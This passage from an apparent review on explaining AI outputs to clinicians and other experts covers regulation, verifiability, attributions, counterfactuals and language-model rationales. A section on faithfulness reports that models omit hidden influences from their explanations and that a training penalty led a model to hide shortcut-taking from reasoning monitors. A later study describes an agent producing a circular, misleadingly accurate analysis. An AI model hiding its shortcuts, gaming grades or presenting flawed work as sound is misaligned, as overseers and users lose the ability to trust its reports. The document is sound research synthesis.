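Validation is also limited, because it gives error rates only for groups of patients. Suppose that on a yes-or-no judgement, a doctor is right for 80% of patients, an AI is right for 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and the AI will be right about 18 of those. If the doctor knows only the error rates, she should always side with the AI, but she will then give up her own correct answer for the other eight. Reasons she can check might help her identify those eight patients, but she gains nothing if they also lead her to overrule the AI in eight cases where it was right.

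Such disagreements also raise the question of accountability. Supporters of explanation say that a doctor who must answer for a decision needs to know why the AI contradicted her, and that without reasons she may follow it simply to avoid blame. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors are accountable for deciding reasonably on all the information they have, and the AI's output is only part of it. They compare the output to clinical guidelines, where about half the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. The comparison is imperfect because a guideline usually says which patients it is for, so the doctor can check whether it covers her patient. She can't do this with a bare risk score unless the developers also say which patients' data they used to train and test the system.

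Patients may also want to contest a decision, especially if a hospital is rationing something scarce such as intensive-care beds, and they can hardly do so without knowing the reasons for it. Blackman and Veerapen accept this as an objection to systems that decide alone, but argue that a clinician who makes the final decision can explain it herself. This works if she had her own reasons. If she followed the score because the system is usually right, the patient can challenge little except the data used to calculate it. The interface should therefore at least record those data and show them.

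Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They are right that a hospital should validate its systems thoroughly, since an explanation cannot make up for poor testing. Whether a system also needs to explain its output depends on the task. They suggest that software that reconstructs images in the background may need no explanations, while a tool that predicts complications may need them if doctors have to judge the reasons for each prediction.

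### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a class that includes many medical devices, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or override the output. Neither article prescribes a type of explanation or expressly requires reasons for every output.

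Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to people affected by a decision, rather than to the professional who makes it. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage of patients, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products, as many medical devices are.

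The Act as adopted in 2024 applied Articles 13 and 14 to the uses in Annex III from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a team should check the current text before planning a release. Haas and colleagues point out that a medical software team has to demonstrate transparency to get certification, but generally cannot test its system in live care until it is certified. Testing prototypes with clinicians can supply some early evidence, but does not guarantee approval.

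In 2016 the US Congress decided that some software that advises clinicians would not count as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must enable clinicians to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on meeting this condition. It recommended describing the software's inputs, method, underlying data and clinical test results in plain language, and pointing out any missing or unusual data for the patient concerned. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, so developers should work from the current version.

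The exemption would probably not cover the ward alert or a radiology system with heatmaps. Software that analyses medical images or signals from monitoring equipment does not qualify, however good its explanations are. The 2022 guidance also ruled out software for time-critical decisions, since a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software outside the exemption has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, but it does not necessarily have to explain its outputs. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved used models that people cannot interpret, and cautions against requiring after-the-fact explanations for them.

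## Choosing a form of explanation the expert can check

Once a team knows what its users will ask, it has to choose a form for the answers. A nurse who wants to know why a system flagged her patient could see a bar chart of readings, a similar past case or a counterfactual. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the user check whether the output is correct.

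Fok and Weld reason that a user who accepts all of the AI's advice will be exactly as accurate as the AI, and one who ignores it will be as accurate as she was before. To do better than both, she has to recognise when the advice is wrong. She can always try to do this by solving the problem herself, but then the AI has saved her no work. An explanation therefore improves her decision only if it helps her spot wrong advice more easily than she could unaided. Fok and Weld expect most explanations not to help, because they describe how the model arrived at its output, which usually leaves open whether the output is right.

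Their main example is a large maze. Finding a way through is slow, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can trace the line and check whether it crosses a wall. A heatmap on a chest X-ray is less useful. It shows the radiologist that the model responded to the lower left lung, which may save her some searching, but she still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia.

Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can let the reader check the answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it classes a film review as positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

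Fok and Weld tabulated 29 published results and judged whether each explanation allowed verification. In the five cases where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such benefit, and in the remaining three, people and AI together did better than either alone even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and the five successes involved mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, not fields like medicine.

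### The cost of checking

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer and book reviews or answer questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a stated probability. Others also saw an explanation, which consisted of highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the test questions.

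On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its probability reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Adding explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two.

The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and test questions, people who saw explanations did worse when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's errors themselves. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than the software's, and participants learned the right answer after every case, so the result is hard to attribute to poor explanations or a lack of feedback. Chen and colleagues later found much the same pattern among tutors who saw written reasons.

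*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so such results need not mean that people cannot help trusting advice that comes with reasons. Checking an explanation often takes about as much effort as doing the task, so people skip it and accept the answer. If this is right, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

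Researchers tested this in five studies with 731 crowd workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI gave the right exit 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route it showed went through a wall.

Highlighting the route reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Describing the route in words (left, up, right and so on) did not help even in the largest mazes, because readers had to trace every step on the maze. In another version, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

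Mazes are a favourable case because every wrong answer had a visible fault, and a wrong diagnosis rarely does. The blue marking also required software that could detect the fault, and that software could have rejected the answer itself. If a team can automate a check, it should do that before asking a nurse to check by hand.

This account may also help explain why experts gain so little from many explanations. A radiologist who can read an X-ray in seconds saves no time by studying a heatmap, but a doctor looking for one allergy in 300 pages of notes would save a lot of time with a link to the right page.

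In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident that people may read little of an explanation. They asked 283 online participants, none of them experts in student support, to predict whether students would drop out of university. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer (in most groups with an explanation) and then answered again. To catch inattentive participants, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction.

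Participants spent under five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. They were apparently still trying, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's answer, and the quickest decisions were no less accurate than the slow ones. They spent about half as long on the AI's answer when it matched their own. The hidden instruction was in an easy case where everyone already agreed with the AI, so they had little reason to read on. This fits the cost-benefit account, although online participants have much less at stake than clinicians.

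Spending longer on an explanation did not necessarily help. People spent longer on bar charts and text than on highlighted data, though all three contained the same information. Only the charts and text made people significantly more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Among people with no AI experience who saw the text, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% switched when it was wrong. That comparison is exploratory, but it suggests that a team gains little by making people read an explanation that doesn't help them check the answer.

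### What an expert can check in each form

A feature attribution for the ward alert described earlier would give the nurse a bar chart of the readings that raised the patient's score most. She can check whether those readings are correct and recent. If the tallest bar is for a very low blood oxygen level and the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger, she can find the error in seconds. If the readings are right, though, she can't tell from the chart whether the patient will deteriorate. Readers often mistake the tallest bar for the thing to treat. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that most attribution methods measure association, and show cause only under assumptions that real data rarely meet.

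Clinicians still like attributions. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five high-risk patients, each with an alert explained in three ways: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a rule listing conditions that were enough to keep the patient in the high-risk group. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants' agreement that the explanation increased their trust averaged 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also scored highest for understanding and most often changed participants' views of which readings mattered.

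These differences are small, and the attributions may have had an advantage because they covered more readings (an average of 5.6, compared with 3.8 for the counterfactuals). The study shows which form clinicians preferred, but not which would help them recognise a false alarm, because all five patients looked high-risk to an expert who reviewed the cases.

Heatmaps are best at exposing a model that responds to the wrong part of an image. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes systems for detecting covid-19 on X-rays that relied on features outside the lungs, such as the marker for a portable machine, which generally meant a sicker patient. A radiologist can see that this is a mistake. But when the heatmap covers a plausible part of the lung, she may assume that the model recognised disease there. *Explainability and Trust in Deep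 Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that clinicians may infer a mechanism where none exists. When the heatmap is misplaced, the diagnosis can still be right, so the radiologist has to read the scan from scratch.

Some outputs need no heatmap because the expert can check them directly. If an AI outlines the heart on a scan, a physician can compare the outline with the image. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* notes that a physician who can do this doesn't need to understand every step inside the network.

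In one of Brown and colleagues' counterfactuals, the patient would not have been classed as high-risk with a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplementary oxygen. A clinician can check that these values describe a healthier patient and, if the system lets her enter them, that the alert disappears. The counterfactual doesn't show her which other changes would have had the same effect, or which of these four mattered most. As with the ward alert, she should not read it as treatment advice.

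Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether 200 lay people misread explanations of a model that predicted disease risk. Participants saw four kinds of explanation and judged statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. When the explanation contained the answer, 68% were right about a chart showing how important each factor was to the model, and 53% about a counterfactual.

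The importance chart was easier to understand, but people did worse with it when judging statements that the explanation could not settle. Only 39% recognised that a counterfactual did not show how important the listed factors were, and significantly fewer recognised the limits of the chart. For example, the chart did not show whether raising someone's insulin would raise their predicted risk. People who read too much into the chart were also more confident than those who didn't.

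Professionals make such mistakes too. In Haas and colleagues' interviews, six professionals at first mistook a counterfactual table for a series of measurements. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits. For example, designers could add a line under the chart to explain that the chart does not predict what would happen if a reading changed.

Showing an expert a similar past case lets her use a skill she already has. A dermatologist can compare two moles, and if a laboratory confirmed the earlier diagnosis, she also has a fact that doesn't depend on the model. But she can't see the similar cases that turned out differently. If seven of the ten closest matches were malignant and the screen shows only three of the malignant ones, she may think the evidence is much clearer than it is. Showing the closest matches for each diagnosis would reduce this risk. Fok and Weld classify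 similar images as an explanation that doesn't allow verification, presumably because a resemblance doesn't establish what the new image shows.

An expert can't check a stated probability from a single case. The hospital can check its calibration over many cases, and she can then use it to decide where to spend her time, for instance by looking harder at answers marked 60% than at those marked 99%. The raw scores may need correcting first, as Bansal and colleagues found with the reviews. Even a calibrated probability doesn't show whether the patient differs from those in the training data, and users may treat a high number as a guarantee, as clinicians in the breast cancer experiment seem to have done.

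When the answer comes from a document, the interface can show the relevant passage. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check details that an AI had extracted from popular science articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and others had a language model's explanation. Those with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, and faster. Those with the explanation were also fast, but missed more errors.

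Some of these errors were easy to disprove, such as an answer that placed a Scottish study in Alberta. For more complex answers, Irons and colleagues think the full text may be safer. Software that looks for passages resembling the AI's answer can also miss a passage that contradicts it.

Other research favours showing sources. In the fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less over-reliance. But users have to read a source to check an answer against it, and some may take the presence of a citation as proof.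 The interface in *Show me the evidence* (2026) put each piece of evidence behind a button. Printing the key sentence beside the answer would make checking easier.

### When faithfulness matters

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. If a passage proves that a patient is allergic to penicillin, the doctor doesn't need to know whether the system used that passage. Fok and Weld are right about explanations that support the answer directly, such as a quotation or a route through a maze, as long as the quotation really is in the patient's notes.

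Attributions, heatmaps and counterfactuals are claims about the model, so if they are false, they are useless for checking it. A radiologist who sees a heatmap over a pen mark has reason to distrust the output only if the model responded to the pen mark. A team should require these explanations to be faithful to the model before considering whether users like them.

An unfaithful explanation may look reasonable. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* notes that slight noise in a heart recording can move a heatmap elsewhere while the prediction stays the same. A team can look for such problems by adding harmless noise to see whether the explanation changes. It can also change the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output moves more than when other inputs are changed. These tests are imperfect, and Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations have produced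 incompatible conclusions about which methods are most faithful.

Users may not notice when an explanation is bad. In *Painting the Black Box White*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) had 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnose heart recordings with the help of suggested diagnoses and written explanations presented as an AI's. A cardiologist had written the explanations, and 40% of them were wrong or partly irrelevant. The residents' trust in diagnostic AI still rose significantly, while the specialists' did not. Trust may have risen because 70% of the suggested diagnoses were right, but the poor explanations evidently did not prevent the increase.

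### When two methods give different reasons

Two methods can both be faithful and still rank the reasons for one prediction differently. A common cause is that they compare the patient with different things. Suppose a simple risk score adds twice the patient's breathing rate to her heart rate. For a score like this, the contribution of each reading is:

contribution = weight × (patient's value − comparison value)

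| | Weight | Patient now | Healthy adult | Patient yesterday | Contribution compared with healthy adult | Contribution compared with yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 2 | 26 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Heartbeats per minute | 1 | 120 | 70 | 110 | 50 | 10 |

Heart rate is the main reason for the patient's high score when she is compared with a healthy adult, but breathing is the main reason when she is compared with herself yesterday, because her heart was already fast then. Both calculations are correct, and in each one the contributions add up exactly to the difference in score (70 and 30, respectively).

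Methods also differ in how they treat a reading they leave out. Suppose a model uses heart rate and ignores breathing. A method that fills in the missing reading with values from other patients gives breathing no credit. A method that estimates the score from the remaining readings may give it some credit, because fast breathing suggests a fast heart rate. Sarpong and Commey explain that the two approaches agree only when the readings are statistically independent, which vital signs are not. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes most disagreement to how methods measure effects rather than to differences in quality.

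Such conflicts are common. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). Of the practitioners interviewed for the 2022 paper, 84% had encountered such conflicts in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

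Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so it usually makes little sense to ask which one is correct. A team can instead ask users which comparison they need and state that comparison on the screen. The cardiologists who wanted to see how laboratory values had changed might prefer a comparison with the patient's earlier results.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they thought when two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. The system predicted up to eight hours ahead that a patient would trigger a hospital alarm. Participants saw each method's top three reasons for two patients. For one patient, the first method's main reason matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, and none of the second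 method's reasons did. For the other, both methods included the right sign but ranked it differently.

The clinicians were not very concerned, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and one doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. But some worried that ambiguous reasons could confuse them. Six of the 14 wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased.

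Their tolerance makes sense if they rely on examining the patient to check an alert and use the explanation only as a suggestion of where to start. But every alert in the study was correct, so the study can't show what happens when a false alarm comes with a plausible reason. A hospital would also probably install only one explanation method. Its staff would not see that another method gave different reasons, and they might spend the first few minutes investigating the wrong reason.

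### Matching the form to the task

The forms below are only starting points, since much of the evidence comes from studies of lay people. No form lets an expert verify a forecast, because the outcome depends partly on events that neither the expert nor the AI can yet observe.

| Task | Form to try first | What the expert can check | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in a document | Key passage, with a link to the full text | Whether the passage supports the answer | In Irons and colleagues' study, about as accurate as the full text, and faster |
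| Checking a plan or route against fixed rules | The plan itself, with any broken rule marked | Each step | Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance in hard mazes, among lay people |
| Finding an abnormality on a scan | An arrow or outline on the image | Whether the abnormality is there | Arrows helped physicians in Gaube and colleagues' trial, where all the advice was right |
| Diagnosing by resemblance | Similar cases with confirmed outcomes, including different ones | How close the resemblance is | Mixed, from small trials with clinicians |
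| Forecasting deterioration | Calibrated probability, with the main readings as pointers | The readings, but not the forecast | Explanations added nothing to a probability for Bansal and colleagues' lay participants; clinicians in Brown and colleagues' study liked attributions best |
| Finding out what would change the output | Counterfactual | The model's output for the changed case | No average gain in accuracy, and lay people often misread it |
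| Auditing a model before release | Heatmaps or attributions for many cases | Whether the model uses irrelevant features | Exposed faulty covid-19 models |

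## Using written explanations from language models

The ward alert could also come with a short written explanation. The nurse might read that the patient's breathing has quickened since midnight and blood oxygen has fallen, a pattern typical of early pneumonia. MYCIN could print English sentences in the 1970s, but only by translating the rules it had just applied. A language model generates text one likely word after another, so it can produce a fluent case for almost any answer, at whatever length the designer wants, and its explanation would probably read just as well if the alert were a false alarm.

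On this ward, a separate model calculates the risk score, and a language model has no access to that calculation. Unless the team gives the language model something like feature attributions, its explanation of the score will be a guess. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that turned SHAP scores, a kind of feature attribution, into prose. Readers understood the model's reasoning much better, but this did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

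In other systems, the language model itself gives the advice. Many current models write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. An interface can show the whole trace, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model writes after the answer.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A language model's explanation of its answer can leave out something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted hints into three models' reasoning traces, the text that looks like a record of how a model reached its answer. The models processed the hints as if they had generated them. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the answers, so traces influence outputs, but the models systematically omitted this influence when explaining their answers. A doctor who asks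 a model why it suggested a drug may therefore get a sound medical reason that had little to do with the suggestion.

Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. The run penalised shortcuts, meaning solutions that earn a good grade without properly doing the task, but the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. During the run, words about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

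In a run that penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, the reasoning mentioned shortcuts less often over time. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

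Google's example concerns a model in training rather than explanations for professionals, but a hospital could create a similar pressure by training a model to write explanations that clinicians rate highly. The model might learn to leave out whatever clinicians dislike reading, such as doubts about missing data, which would raise its ratings but make its explanations less faithful.

A team can test for omissions by changing something that should not matter, such as the order in which it lists the possible diagnoses. If the answer changes but the rationale still gives only medical reasons, it omits part of the cause. Passing this test does not prove that a rationale is faithful, because the team can only test for influences it has thought of.

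### Visual puzzles and logic questions

An unfaithful rationale might still help someone decide, if its arguments are good. Cohen and colleagues tested this in three studies, and the results varied widely by task. All participants were university students with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so none of the results come from professionals working in their own field.

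In the staged study of visual puzzles described earlier, explanations made 27 students more confident but no more accurate. In the 206 cases where a student had at first disagreed with the AI, the explanations evidently did not help students find its errors. When the AI was wrong in these cases, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

The other two studies used separate groups of 20 students, and the AI was right on six of every ten questions. One used visual puzzles again, and the other used logic questions from a law-school admission test.

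| Task and support | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

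The last column follows from the other two by the formula given earlier. For the model's rationales on the logic questions:

0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 53.5% + 19.0% = 72.5%

Accepting every AI answer would have given a score of 60%. These students lost 6.5 points by rejecting right answers but gained 19 by correcting wrong ones. On the puzzles, students with rationales lost 9.5 points and gained only 6.5, so they finished 3 points below the AI. They corrected few of the AI's mistakes, but this is only weak evidence that the rationales hid those mistakes, because the differences between formats were not quite statistically significant.

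The result for logic is much stronger. Students who saw the model's rationales did significantly better than every other group, scoring 24 points higher than those who saw only the answer. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Even so, students with the rationales left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

### Why the logic questions went better

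Fok and Weld's account of verifiability offers one explanation. All the premises of a logic question are on the page, so a student can check each step of an argument against the text. A rationale about a visual pattern is harder to check because the student has to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that rationales work better when the task is also in words.

But this can't be the full explanation, because the expert's rationales were also in words, about the same printed text, and students who saw them scored only 55.5%. Bansal and colleagues had used these explanations on questions of the same kind and found no gain over showing the answer and its probability. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten problems in the style of the same test. Those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning did no better than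 those who saw only its answer.

The results may also differ because the models received different instructions. The researchers asked for an explanation of the model's preferred answer to each puzzle, but for a short explanation of all four options on each logic question. Students answering the logic questions could therefore have read the case for an option the AI had rejected and noticed that it was better. The studies also used different models, and the one that explained the puzzles sometimes needed help counting the shapes.

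Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. A fairly simple experiment could separate them by using the same model and questions and showing half the participants reasons for the chosen answer only. Meanwhile, a team building a diagnostic tool has some reason to try a few lines on each likely diagnosis instead of a longer argument for the first one.

### Full traces, summaries and reasons on both sides

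Teams that use a commercial model may not be able to show the full trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

Summaries are easier to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated full traces from the model DeepSeek R1 as the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding of the formats they saw. But that ease can mislead readers. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, summaries significantly raised trust without improving performance. Full traces from an open-weight model, whose intermediate text was especially long, made performance worse. Participants in every group substantially overestimated how well they had done.

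Palod and colleagues compared more formats, using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates online, 25 per group, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were correct, and half of the answers were. Participants also said beforehand how familiar each problem was. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements, where guessing would give 50%.

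| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

The results are less clear than the paper's conclusion that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 46.9% when they saw both sets of arguments. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the margin of error on this difference is at least 14 points either way. Full traces left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, at 54.0%, but raised acceptance of right ones from 60.4% to 75.0%. Overall accuracy was 60.4% both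 with full traces and with arguments for and against.

Professionals will often be like the people in the first column, who thought they knew the answer. For them, no explanation gave higher accuracy than the bare answer, and arguments on both sides gave the lowest accuracy. These percentages probably rest on few judgements, since the researchers deliberately chose problems that most participants couldn't solve. Still, a model that can argue for a wrong answer can also invent a good objection to a right one, which might lead an expert to abandon a correct judgement. In one of the imaging trials described earlier, however, seeing evidence for and against a diagnosis made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs. Arguments on both sides are worth testing with experts, as long as the test also counts the right answers they abandon.

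Participants were poor judges of which text revealed the AI's reasoning. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full trace, even though a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards.

For most expert users, the full trace is a poor default. If the supplier provides it, the hospital can store it for engineers who investigate errors. It is reasonable to test a summary against showing no reasons, but the screen should include it only if it improves decisions.

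### Tone and length

Designers might hope to avoid over-reliance by removing persuasive language from explanations. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people online to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Some participants saw only a language model's predictions, while others also saw explanations that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

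The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. Only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance over the prediction alone, although the researchers had expected people to follow the AI more as the wording became more persuasive. The extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off, and participants took longer to decide after reading them. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance on explained predictions came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

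So a neutral tone does not make an explanation safe. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) also found that explanations best preserved trust in wrong answers when they resembled neutral, well-evidenced expert communication. Clinical displays should still avoid exaggeration, but removing it solves only a small part of the problem. The tutors described earlier accepted more wrong verdicts after reading ordinary written reasons.

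Palod and colleagues drew on a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, in which people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they saw its default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. If a team asks users whether they would like more detail, users may choose the longer version only because it makes them more confident.

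### Stated uncertainty

A language model can also generate a confidence figure, but this figure is itself generated text. In their logic study, Cohen and colleagues prompted the model for its confidence in each option. It often gave very high figures for wrong answers, and students who saw the figures did no better than those who saw only the answer.

The puzzle probabilities came from a different kind of system, a neural network that scored all eight options. Its scores were often spread across several options, which gave students a useful warning. To check how much information the scores contained, the researchers applied a simple rule to the same students' answers. They used the AI's answer if its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, so the students had not made full use of the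 probabilities.

The researchers had not calibrated either set of numbers, and a hospital should do so before showing them. Inconsistencies in a written explanation can also signal uncertainty. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, so editing them out could remove a useful warning.

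### When there is more output than anyone can review

Many language models now work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and return a finished report, program or analysis, so the user has to judge a whole piece of work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company using an agent on a data-science task. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave.

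The data did not record who had left, a gap noted in the written brief. By default, the agent made up a substitute from some of the other variables, then used the same variables to predict it. The resulting model could appear more than 90% accurate, but the figure was meaningless because the calculation was circular. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had models with this kind of flaw. None of the 11 noticed, although four had relatively high data-science expertise.

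Participants in the upper half of the range for understanding their work completed 30% of what was required on average, while the others completed 76%. Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Two participants had agents check the work and submitted everything the brief required, but neither found the circular calculation.

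Careful reading did not catch every error either. In a later exercise without AI, participants reviewed a flawed analysis of how staff used a software tool. Seventy per cent noticed that it had wrongly excluded people who did not use the tool, which they could find by reading the text. Nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean although the reported correlation was practically zero (−0.005), an error they had to compare the text with the number to catch.

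The study was small, took place at one company and imposed a tight time limit, so it can't show how often such errors survive in ordinary work. But users commonly complain about the volume of output. Ten of the 14 researchers in *Atlas* (2026), all of whom used agents in their work, said it overwhelmed them, and four said their runs typically lasted eight hours or more. Yet 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted more transparency about what the agent was doing. These findings are compatible, because a user can have too much to read and still be unable to find the step she wants to check.

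One way to deal with this is to divide the work into separate claims and put the evidence beside each. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes a workbook in which two evaluation staff reviewed 507 findings that an agent had collected about scholars' work. Each finding appeared with its source and the agent's reasoning, and the designers left out details that would give the reviewers more to take in without helping them judge the finding. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that reviewers catch more errors with this layout than with a finished report that includes links.

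Ma and colleagues recommend smaller steps and a prominent list of what to check. In their task, the most useful explanation might have been two short lists: the variables the agent had used to fill in the missing data and those it had used for prediction. A data scientist could have seen the overlap in seconds.

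## Choosing how much to show

A data scientist would learn almost nothing about the rest of the agent's work from the two lists of variables suggested for its analysis, but they might be all she needs to find its worst mistake. "More explanation" can mean at least five different things, as a fuller version of the ward alert would show, yet teams often treat the amount of explanation as a single quantity to increase or reduce.

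| What increases | A fuller version of the ward alert |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Also covers the system's training data and the patients it tends to get wrong |
| Faithfulness | Shows how the model combined the readings, not a simpler rule that usually gives the same result |
| Number of items | Lists ten readings instead of three |
| Number of words | Describes the same three readings in a paragraph instead of a line |
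| Kinds of explanation | Adds a similar past case and a counterfactual to the bar chart |
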